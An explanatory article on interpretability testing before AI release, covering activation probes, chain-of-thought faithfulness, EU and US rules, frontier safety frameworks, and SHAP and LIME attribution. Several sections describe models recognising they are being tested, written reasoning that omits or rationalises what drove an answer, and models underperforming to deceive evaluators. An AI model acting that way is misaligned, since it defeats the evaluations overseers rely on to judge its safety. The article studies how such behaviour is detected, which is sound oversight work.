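# Interpretability testing of AI models before release: what it checks and why few organisations do it consistently

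## What it means to test a model for interpretability

Interpretability testing means checking, before an organisation releases an AI model, whether people can explain the model's outputs and whether its internal workings show problems that its outputs do not. These two checks use different tools and serve different audiences, and treating them as one causes much confusion.

If a bank's model scores a loan application and recommends refusing it, the applicant will want to know why. So will the loan officer, who has to decide whether to follow the recommendation. Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent AI*, a white paper from the Vector Institute in Toronto, note that fair-lending rules also oblige lenders to justify such decisions. The bank needs a short, accurate explanation of that one case, for example that the applicant's debts were high relative to income and that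 this affected the score more than anything else did. Neither the applicant nor the officer needs to know how the whole network works.

In 2026, the AI developer Anthropic tested its language model Claude Mythos Preview in simulated conversations. In one of them, the model played a shopping assistant on a fictional darknet marketplace, and a simulated user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused, and its written reasoning treated the request as real. But according to the model's system card (the developer's report on the tests it ran on the model at release), a tool that turns the model's internal numbers into text produced the phrase "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation". If that reading is right, the refusal is weaker evidence than it looks, since the model might behave differently when nothing suggests a test. Researchers use the term "evaluation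 awareness" for a model's recognition, stated or not, that someone is testing it.

The bank wants explainability, the ability to give people an understandable and accurate reason for a particular output. The laboratory wants internal inspection, which means examining the numbers inside the model rather than its outputs. Ramachandram and colleagues use "interpretability" only for understanding how a model works internally. Orgad, Barez and colleagues also use it for explaining particular behaviours in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026). A bank and a laboratory can therefore both report "interpretability testing" even if their tests have nothing in common.

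### What there is to inspect

A language model processes text by doing arithmetic with its weights, usually billions of numbers that are set during training and stay the same for every user and every prompt. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which uses its own weights to rewrite them. The numbers produced along the way are called activations. They change with every input, and there is a separate list for each token position at each layer. In a research paper, "an activation" can mean just one of these lists. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), for instance, works with the list at a single token position from layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, a model whose weights anyone can download.

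An analyst can understand a simple enough model by reading its weights. If a bank uses a linear regression with eight inputs, for example, the weights show how much each input affects the result. This stops working long before a model has billions of weights, and nobody can make sense of a list of thousands of activations by reading it either.

What researchers can do is treat the list as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers, and look for a direction along which something of interest varies. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, did this for the difference between tests and ordinary use. They took 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work, where one prompt in each pair (x⁺) tells the model that it is talking to a real user and the other (x⁻) that it is talking to an AI evaluator. At a given layer they recorded the activation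 *a* at the last token of every prompt, averaged the differences, and scaled the result to length one:

v = (1/16) Σ [a(xᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ⁻)],  v̂ = v / ‖v‖

The score of a new prompt x is then a(x) · v̂, which measures how far its activation lies along the direction. The higher the score, the more the activation resembles those from real conversations rather than those from tests.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the real-user prompts average (4, 1) while the evaluator prompts average (1, 5). The difference is (3, −4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, −0.8). A new prompt with activation (2, 3) scores 1.2 − 2.4 = −1.2, and one with activation (5, 1) scores 3 − 0.8 = 2.2, so the first looks more like a test.

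These tests require access to the model's activations, which many testers don't have. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual terms for levels of access. Black-box access lets a tester choose inputs and see outputs. White-box access gives the tester everything, including weights, activations, gradients (how the output would shift if some number changed slightly) and the freedom to train the model further. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. The paper also describes "de facto white-box" access, in which an outside tester can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its weights, as a way to limit leaks.

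Access often determines which kind of testing is possible. A deployer, meaning an organisation that puts a model to use, may rent it through an interface that exposes only inputs and outputs, while the developer that trained the model has the weights. Orgad and colleagues point out that safety worries about the most powerful models motivate much of this research, yet most methods need weights and activations that the owners of those models keep private.

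### Three questions a test can ask

An explainability test checks whether someone can explain a model's output to the person who needs the reason. It requires one decision, an explanation of it, and that person. The test measures the person more than the model. For example, it can check whether a loan applicant can name what would have to change for a different decision, or whether a loan officer overrules the model in the right cases more often than before. Ramachandram and colleagues distinguish tests with real users doing their real work, tests with lay participants on simplified tasks, and calculations that involve no people. A pass would mean that the person understood the reason and could use it.

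If a loan officer found an explanation satisfying, that would not mean it gave the true reason for the model's decision. Ramachandram and colleagues describe 2023 work by Han and colleagues in which laypeople based their trust on how accurately an explanation represented the model, while domain experts based theirs on how well it matched what they already believed. If that holds for lending, an experienced loan officer could rather easily accept a wrong reason.

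An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model actually computed. The true causes of an output are usually unknown, so a tester has nothing to compare the explanation with. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by treating an explanation as a prediction. Gemma-3-27B, asked to describe a short program, misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. The proposed explanation was that the parameter names, "max" and "min", had misled the model. If so, renaming them should remove the error. With the names "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

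To test an explanation of a model's behaviour, testers edit the model's inputs and measure how its behaviour changes after each edit. They don't need to look inside the model. A pass means that the edits that should matter according to the explanation do change the behaviour, and the others don't. For example, if a bank's stated reason for refusing a loan is the applicant's debt relative to income, rerunning the application with smaller debts should change the score, but changing the applicant's postcode should not.

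Looking inside a model does not guarantee a better explanation of its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also query one of three tools that read activations. None of the tools improved the agents' predictions over the transcript alone, on either of the two models studied. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. The tool that describes activations in plain language produced an explicit statement that one caused the other for 0.6% of the edits that did change behaviour. The same kinds of tools have helped investigators with models in which researchers had planted a flaw, so the result is evidence against using them to explain everyday behaviour, not against using them to detect flaws.

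A laboratory that tests a model for interpretability wants to know whether the model's internals show a mechanism that behavioural tests missed. The test needs white-box access (or something close to it), a set of prompts and usually a concept to look for. It produces scores or text descriptions of activations. A model passes when testers look for a problem with a tool that has been shown to detect it and find nothing, so the reassurance a pass gives is limited by how good the tool is.

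Heidari and colleagues applied their score to six models with downloadable weights. At the best layer of each model, it separated test prompts from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. (AUROC is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen pair, one prompt of each kind, correctly; guessing gives 0.5.) But another language model, grading the six models' outputs on a set of test questions, found no awareness of a test in at least 93.9% of each model's outputs, so someone reading only the outputs would have seen almost no sign of it.

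It is less certain whether the score picks up recognition of a test. The ordinary prompts came from real users' chats and the test prompts from benchmarks, so the score could instead reflect differences in style or subject. Directions chosen at random did not separate the two sets in the same way, which suggests that not just any direction would do so, but this does not rule out style or subject as the cause. Across individual prompts, the score was also only weakly correlated with whether a model mentioned being tested, with a rank correlation below 0.19 in every model at every layer.

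Anthropic reports that in simulated audits of Mythos Preview, 83.0% of the model's turns showed no evaluation awareness, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed some, mostly unstated. In the control, which used transcripts of ordinary coding work inside the company, seven of about 2,700 turns showed any. A second tool, a probe (a small classifier that detects a concept from activations), agreed only weakly with the tool that produced these figures, so a model could pass with one and fail with the other. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which describes the first tool, warns that the tool's readings can be wrong and sometimes include details that appear nowhere in the transcript.

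### Behavioural tests and documentation

A behavioural test checks whether a model's outputs are correct, safe or fair, using only its inputs and outputs. The edited-prompt experiments above also use only inputs and outputs, but they count as interpretability testing because they test an explanation of the behaviour rather than the behaviour itself. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, meaning access to inputs and outputs, because the results are sure to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice, whatever its inner workings.

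Casper and colleagues put more weight on the limits of such evidence. They argue that there are far too many possible inputs to try, that results depend on which ones the tester thinks of, and that a developer who knows the test cases can correct the outputs on those cases without fixing the flaw. The two papers are compatible, since one sets a minimum and the other objects to stopping there. Evaluation awareness makes the phrase "in practice" harder to justify, though. A behavioural result holds for the inputs that the tester tried, and it may not hold in real use if the model can tell the two apart.

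Documentation covers how people built and deployed a system, including its training data, source code, design choices and earlier test results. Casper and colleagues call access to this information "outside-the-box" access. These records can point a tester to likely problems, but a bank could have complete records on its model and still not know why the model rejected a particular applicant.

### Why a written chain of thought is not enough

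Many language models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model generates these steps token by token, as it does the answer, and nothing in that process ensures that they mention what determined the answer, even when they read like a plain explanation of it.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) measured one kind of omission. Young added hints, such as a suggested answer, to multiple-choice questions and, where a hint changed the model's choice, checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Across 12 models, the acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A cruder keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, which may be all that a customer sees. Young interprets this gap as a sign that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it, but the study examined only text,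 so it can't distinguish suppression from a habit of writing brief answers. The rates also depend on the grading method, as three ways of classifying the same cases gave figures up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

A model can also keep writing reasoning steps after its answer has settled. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut off two large models partway through their reasoning and tried to predict the final answer by probing the activations, forcing the model to answer immediately, or having another language model read the text so far. On questions that mostly need recall, the probe and the forced answer became accurate long before the model reading the text did. On graduate-level science questions, the accuracy of all three methods rose almost together for DeepSeek-R1, which suggests that the written reasoning helped produce the answer. For GPT-OSS, the gap narrowed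 on the harder questions but did not close. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) describe a similar pattern, in which further reasoning after a certain point (often a single step) leaves the probability of the answer unchanged.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that a model's written reasoning explains its choices. The researchers studied models choosing whether to call an external tool. A probe could predict the choice from activations, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. Altering the activations reversed the choice in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the model often then wrote reasoning that justified the new choice.

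Some models do rely on their chain of thought. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports an experiment that removed steps and checked whether the answer changed. Fewer than 18% of steps proved necessary in general-purpose models, but 74–88% did in OpenAI's o4-mini on five of six tasks. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that even an imperfect chain of thought can help people catch bad behaviour. The bank can therefore treat a model's explanation of a refused loan as a hypothesis and check it by editing the application and running the model again.

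### No agreed pass mark

Interpretability has no agreed pass mark, so an organisation deciding whether to test for it has no threshold to aim for. Accuracy is easy to specify by comparison, because two testers with the same labelled cases can count the share that a model gets right, and a bank can write "at least 95%" into a contract. Orgad and colleagues write that the interpretability field "lacks clear signals of success" of the kind that benchmarks give the rest of machine learning. Ramachandram and colleagues find the same gap in regulation, where few texts define a sufficient explanation and most do not specify how anyone should evaluate one.

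Researchers set thresholds for their own purposes. Karvonen and colleagues, for example, count an edit as changing a behaviour if it moves the rate by at least 50 percentage points. That was a reasonable choice for one experiment, but nobody has adopted it as a standard for release. A single number probably would not work for every test anyway, because one test measures a loan officer's understanding, another the effect of an edited prompt, and a third the activations at some layer. A developer or bank that calls its model interpretable tells readers very little unless it also states which of these it tested, with what access, and what result it would have counted as a failure.

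## What laws, standards and company policies require before release

None of the laws and standards below requires an organisation to inspect a model's internals before releasing it. The rules for lending and similar decisions require someone to explain outputs, while those for the largest general-purpose models require developers to assess risk but mostly let them choose the method. A company could probably comply with all of them without examining a model's activations, although one European text comes close enough to requiring internal inspection that it needs a careful reading.

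### Duties to explain outputs

The EU's AI Act applies its explainability duties to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for credit assessment. Article 13, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider (roughly, whoever develops the system and puts it on the market) to design it so that deployers can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must also supply instructions for use that state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The instructions must describe the system's ability to help explain its output too, but only "where applicable". The article doesn't define when that is, or how good the explanation must be.

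"Interpret" may also mean only understanding what an output stands for and how reliable it is here. A loan officer who knows that a score of 0.3 means a 30% chance of default, and that the model does worse on self-employed applicants, can interpret the score and use it sensibly without knowing why a particular applicant received it. On that reading, a provider could satisfy the general duty without explaining any individual output.

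Article 14, also in the European Commission's text, concerns the people who oversee the system in use. They must be able to interpret its output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available", stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, and overrule it. The duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate". It gives providers a reason to ship explanation tools with the system, and leaving them out becomes harder to justify as the tools improve. But these tools help someone such as a loan officer assess a single case, and the article does not mention the model's weights or activations.

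Article 86, in the European Commission's text, separately entitles people affected by a decision based on a high-risk system to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank might be able to provide this without knowing much about the model. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must let consumers challenge the decision effectively, which is harder to achieve.

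Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already give the same right. Data-protection law often does, so the new right may have limited practical effect, an analysis from AlgoSoc suggests. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the data-protection right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case in which a mobile operator had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles behind the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. Disclosing a model's internals in full might therefore not count as an explanation.

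An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 gave lenders more time to prepare. It moved the start date of the Act's requirements for credit assessment and other stand-alone high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety legislation, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

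The transitional rules, set out in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, soften this further. For a high-risk system on the market before the new date, the Act applies to its operators only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private bank that launches a lending model in early 2027 and does not significantly change its design might never come under Article 13.

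The start date of Article 86 is less clear. The amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so by its wording it has applied since August 2026. But the postponed part contains the rules for deciding which systems count as high-risk, and the exemption for older systems seems to cover the whole Act. Someone denied a loan today would probably do better to rely on data-protection law.

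US law on credit refusals is much older and in one respect stricter. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, gives a refused applicant the right to the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. A lender cannot give "You did not reach our qualifying score" as a reason. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

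That amounts to a legal requirement that stated reasons be faithful to the model, however complicated the model is. A lender with a linear scorecard can meet it by deriving its reasons from the weights. With a language model, a plausible reason can be wrong, and Regulation B does not prescribe a test for detecting this.

### Duties to assess risk by a suitable method

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the 2026 amendment did not postpone them. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code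 of Practice*, 2025).

The details are in a voluntary code. Developers can sign it as one way to show that they comply, or decline and show compliance by other means. The relevant part, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, assumes that only about 5 to 15 companies will fall under it.

The chapter requires "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations". Its examples of methods include benchmarks, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), studies of how much a model helps people with a task, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a particular flaw. Inspecting a model's internals is not among the examples. Elsewhere, the chapter lists "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" as a possible source of systemic risk. Signatories must consider this when they identify risks, but they do not have to measure it.

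An appendix on resources for evaluation teams covers access to model internals. These teams must have adequate access to the model, "including, as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits". Logits are the raw scores used to choose each next token. The appendix also covers access for independent outside evaluators, whom signatories must normally involve as well, and gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations.

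An outside tester given all this access could properly inspect the model's internals. But "as appropriate" doesn't specify how much access the developer must give, and the developer has to weigh access against the risk of leaks. After release, outside evaluators are supposed to get only the model, its chains of thought if there are any, and a version with the fewest safety restrictions. This list doesn't mention activations, and the developer can supply everything on it through an ordinary interface.

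A better argument that the chapter could require internal inspection is based on evaluation awareness. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, and the glossary's definition of deception covers a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms. "State of the art" means the forefront of research, beyond best practice. If reading activations turned out to be the best way to catch a model that recognises tests, a developer that relied on outputs alone would have trouble claiming that its evaluation met the standard, even without any change to the text.

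The evidence doesn't yet support that. When Anthropic looked for evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview, its two internal tools agreed only weakly, which makes it hard to justify requiring either. The techniques the chapter suggests for this purpose are also conventional, such as fine-tuning, better prompts and more computing time, and its preamble accepts a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk. Orgad and colleagues go further than the drafters, arguing that nobody can fully establish what a model is optimising for without interpretability. If they are right, the lack of interpretability in the chapter's list of example methods is a serious omission.

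An internal result could still stop a release under the chapter, because signatories may proceed only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise they must take measures such as withholding the model, restricting it or adding safeguards, and then assess it again. The thresholds for that judgment must refer to the model's capabilities and may also refer to its tendencies. Signatories must also leave a safety margin for flaws in their own evaluations.

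Suppose a model scores below the danger threshold on a cyber-attack test, but a probe suggests it recognised the test. The probe result makes the low score less trustworthy, though it doesn't show that the model is dangerous. The lower trust calls for a wider margin, and the model might no longer pass. The developer initially decides whether it does, and must justify the decision in a report to the Commission's AI Office. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to the risk and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, but it doesn't have to include samples of activations.

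California has a similar but less demanding law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. It does not prescribe a method for those assessments.

On 17 April 2026, three federal banking agencies replaced SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's well-known 2011 supervisory guidance for American banks on testing models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is the letter that supersedes it. Older articles on explainable AI in finance often cite SR 11-7, but it is no longer in force.

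The new guidance still covers checking whether a model's design makes sense for its purpose ("conceptual soundness"), comparing its predictions with outcomes, and products that banks buy from vendors. But a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, excludes generative and agentic AI because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving" (*Model Risk Management*, 2026). The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism".

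Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* points out that the guidance still covers other kinds of AI. It therefore applies to a bank's conventional credit-scoring model but not to a language model that reads the same applications, even though the conventional model is usually easier to explain. The OCC says the agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, so the gap may not last.

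### Voluntary standards

The *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, lists "explainable and interpretable" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. The framework is voluntary and recommends that organisations explain, validate and document their models and interpret the output in context. NIST uses "explainability" for an account of the mechanisms behind a system's operation and "interpretability" for the meaning of its output given its purpose. Ramachandram and colleagues use "interpretability" in nearly the opposite way, so two organisations could mean different things by the word depending on which source they follow.

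The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission publish two relevant documents. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and impact assessments, and an auditor can certify the organisation against it. The certificate covers the management system and does not show that anyone can explain a given model's outputs or has examined its internals. ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) is more relevant because it describes approaches to explainability and interpretability, but it is a guide to possible methods and does not set a test that models must pass.

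### What developers have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed the European code, which obliges them to keep a safety framework and to record how and why they change it. All three had published frameworks before the code existed and have revised them repeatedly, so any commitment cited from a framework needs the date of the version it comes from.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cyber-attacks and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A test result can therefore block a release, but the tests for these thresholds are mainly behavioural and measure what a model can do.

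The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* deals more directly with models that might deceive their developers. It initially proposes automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning. It says this may no longer be enough once a model can reason effectively in ways people cannot monitor, and leaves what to do then as a research question. Inspecting the model's internals is an obvious candidate, but the framework does not commit Google DeepMind to it.

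The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since replaced, required an "affirmative case" for any model able to automate the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic would have had to explain why the risk from misaligned goals was acceptable and give evidence about the model's alignment. Inspecting the model's internals could have supplied some of that evidence, but the policy did not require it.

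The most specific promise about interpretability comes from an essay rather than any of these frameworks. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the company a goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He compared the tools he had in mind to a brain scan, and expected Anthropic to use them in testing and deploying its most capable models.

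Anthropic now runs internal tools on models before release, so part of the expectation has come true. The reliability part is in doubt, because Anthropic's warning about its text-producing tool still applies and 2027 is less than three months away. "Most model problems" is also difficult to check, because nobody has a complete list of a model's problems. There is no penalty for missing the goal, and Amodei did not make any release depend on meeting it.

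### A bank that buys a language model

Suppose a bank rents a general-purpose language model through an interface and sets it up to read loan applications and recommend whether to approve them. The bank has no access to the model's weights.

In the EU, the bank must first work out its role under the AI Act. If it buys a finished lending product, the vendor is the provider and must supply an interpretable system with instructions. But under Article 25, an organisation that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. This probably applies to the bank. From December 2027 it would have to make the system's output interpretable for its loan officers, document its accuracy, and give the officers a practical way to overrule it. It would also have to give refused applicants an explanation, under Article 86 or data-protection law.

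The model's developer has separate duties, but they are of limited help to the bank. The European Commission's chapter requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber-attacks; and large-scale manipulation. It does not require them to examine unfair refusals of credit, although a developer might identify discrimination as a further risk. The developer sends its full report to the AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary. Even if the developer had inspected the model's internals thoroughly, the bank would learn little about why the model turns down loans.

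In the US, Regulation B requires the bank to give accurate and specific reasons when it refuses credit, but the 2026 guidance on model risk does not explain how to validate a language model for this purpose. Suppose the model recommends refusing an application and writes that the applicant's debts are too high. The loan officer follows the recommendation and copies the reason into the letter. If the recommendation was actually based on a gap in the applicant's employment history, the letter gives the wrong reason, even if the debts are high.

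The bank could check for this error before launch by lowering the debts in some test applications, filling the employment gaps in others, and running them all again. Regulation B does not specifically require this check, but a bank that skips it has little reason to believe its letters are accurate.

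## Explaining single predictions with feature attribution

Editing a few applications by hand shows whether particular inputs matter to a lending model. Feature attribution does this more systematically by dividing one prediction among the inputs that produced it. For a refused loan, it might assign −0.20 to debt, −0.08 to employment history and +0.03 to income. A bank that has to give reasons for the refusal can cite the inputs with the most negative values. Explaining predictions this way is called explainability testing. Most versions need only the model's inputs and outputs and are not designed to find problems hidden in its internals.

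The best-known method is SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations", which *Rule of Thumb* (2026) describes as often the first technique practitioners use. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, SHAP (64%) came second to "feature importance" (72%). Feature importance ranks inputs for the model as a whole, so SHAP was the more popular of the two for explaining individual decisions.

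The use of explanation methods varies more in medical research. *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* found that 21 of the 22 studies that used such methods used SHAP. In *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, 45 studies used feature-importance rankings and only nine used SHAP. Many medical models come with no explanation. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found an explicit explainability method in only 16 of 169 studies.

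### The Shapley value

SHAP takes its central idea from game theory. If a team wins a prize, the Shapley value divides it by considering every order in which the members could have joined, and paying each member the average amount that they added on joining. For a model, the members are the inputs and the prize is the prediction. The value for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

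where F is the set of all inputs and the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i. f(S) is the model's average output when only the inputs in S are known. The second bracket is therefore the change from learning input i, and the first is the share of orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before it.

Suppose a loan model has two inputs, income and debt. It gives one applicant an approval probability of 0.30 with neither known, 0.50 with income only, 0.20 with debt only and 0.60 with both. There are two possible orders:

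| Order | Change from income | Change from debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 |
| Debt first | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0 |

Income gets all the credit for the rise from 0.30 to 0.60, even though debt changed the output both times. This applicant's debts count against someone whose income is unknown but in favour of someone with this applicant's income, perhaps because the model treats them as a sign of reliable repayment. The two effects cancel in the average, so debt gets no credit.

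An input can therefore have an attribution of zero and still affect the prediction. This matters most when someone is checking that a model ignores an input, such as the applicant's age. A reviewer who approves a model because age has an attribution of zero could be approving one that uses age in every decision.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, gave a mathematical reason for preferring Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee wanted attributions that add up to the prediction, give nothing to missing inputs, and never fall when a model changes so that an input contributes more. They proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values meet all three conditions. But the proof assumes that the analyst has already decided how to treat unknown inputs, and two analysts who decide differently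 can get different attributions for the same prediction.

### How SHAP estimates it

The formula is hard to apply directly. The number of subsets doubles with each input, so a model with 20 inputs has 1,048,576 of them. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast in general as inputs are added. Most models also can't process an application with the income left blank.

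Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version in Lundberg and Lee's paper, deals with both problems in four steps:

1. Choose a subset of the inputs and keep the applicant's real values for them.
2. Fill in the rest with values from other applicants, run the model on each combination, and average the outputs. This average serves as f(S).
3. Repeat for many subsets, and give each one the weight (M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)], where M is the number of inputs, s is the number kept, and C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s inputs from M.
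4. Fit a weighted linear regression that predicts the averages from which inputs were kept, and force it to match the model's output when all inputs are known and when none are. The coefficients are the SHAP values.

With ten inputs, a subset that keeps one has a weight of 0.1, while one that keeps five has a weight of about 0.0014. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) explains that the regression would give exact Shapley values if it included every subset. Since most subsets contribute little, Kernel SHAP draws a sample that favours those with large weights.

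SHAP values are easier to compute for some kinds of model. For a linear model with independent inputs, an input's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. An applicant with average debts therefore gets a SHAP value of zero for debt, however large its weight. Later work added a faster method for models built from decision trees. These include gradient boosting models, which made up 32% of the AI uses in the Bank of England's 2024 survey.

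Step 2 treats the inputs as independent of each other, so it can give a 22-year-old applicant someone else's 30 years of employment. The explanation then depends partly on how the model scores people who could not exist. It also depends on which other applicants are used for comparison. If the bank approved all of them, SHAP explains why this applicant scored differently from approved customers rather than from everyone who applied.

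Fraud models are especially exposed to distorted SHAP explanations because fraud is rare and teams often add synthetic cases to balance the data. *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (2026) cites Zafar and Wu, who found that adding these cases before splitting the data into training and test sets distorts the background data SHAP uses and makes its explanations less faithful.

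### LIME

LIME is an older method that also fits a simple linear model around one prediction. It creates variations of the input, runs the original model on them, and gives more weight to variations closer to the input. It varies text by removing words, and images by replacing patches with the average of their surroundings. It also penalises complicated explanations, which keeps the list of reasons short.

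LIME differs from Kernel SHAP mainly in its weights, which were chosen by judgment. In the loan example, if each unknown input divides a case's weight by four and the penalty is left out, the best fit starts from 0.172 and gives 0.36 to income and 0.06 to debt. These add up to 0.592, slightly less than the model's output of 0.60, and debt now appears to have helped the applicant a little.

### Checking the explanation against the model

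A commentary from CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, lists three limits of SHAP and LIME: their explanations can be unstable, they may be inaccurate, and there is no known right answer to compare them with. Testers therefore rely on indirect checks.

One check deletes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and measures how much the prediction changes. In the loan example, hiding income lowers the approval probability from 0.60 to 0.20, while hiding debt lowers it only to 0.50, so SHAP has ranked them correctly. The check also shows that debt affects the prediction, even though SHAP gave it a value of zero. *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* uses two measures of this kind. "Comprehensiveness" is the change after removing the top inputs, which should be large, and "sufficiency" is the change after keeping only those inputs,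 which should be small. The paper uses them partly because earlier research found that widely used fidelity measures can be about 30% away from their expected values.

A deletion test has to replace the deleted input with something, just as SHAP does. If both use the same unrealistic combinations of values, a flawed explanation can pass because the test has the same flaw. A tester can reduce this risk by replacing values only with ones that plausibly go together, such as the income and job title of the same real person.

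Another check randomises the model's weights. If an explanation stays the same afterwards, it cannot depend on what the model learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed this check for saliency maps, which are attributions that highlight the pixels behind a prediction. It compared an image classifier's maps before and after randomising the weights in three ways: all at once, layer by layer until every layer was random, and one layer at a time with the others left intact. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the model's weights or its training data.

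In follow-up work, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight methods on images and found that a variant of SHAP for neural networks did respond to randomised weights. For another method, integrated gradients, the rank correlation between the original and new maps fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomised. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the images. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the right answer, even Guided Backpropagation passed.

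All of this is fairly old research on image classifiers, and it supports only a modest use of the test. Failing is a reason to examine a method more closely, but passing is weak evidence that its explanations are correct, because they can change with the model's weights and still be wrong for every set of weights.

Testers can also compare methods. For the same loan, SHAP gave debt 0 and the LIME-style fit gave it 0.06, though both calculations were correct. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), an early paper on the ideas behind SHAP, found that the choice of weights significantly changes which inputs get credit for effects that don't simply add up. Because disagreement between SHAP and LIME can't show which of them is wrong, a bank should test the disputed reason directly before putting it in a letter. Agreement is only partly reassuring, because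 the two methods hide inputs in similar ways.

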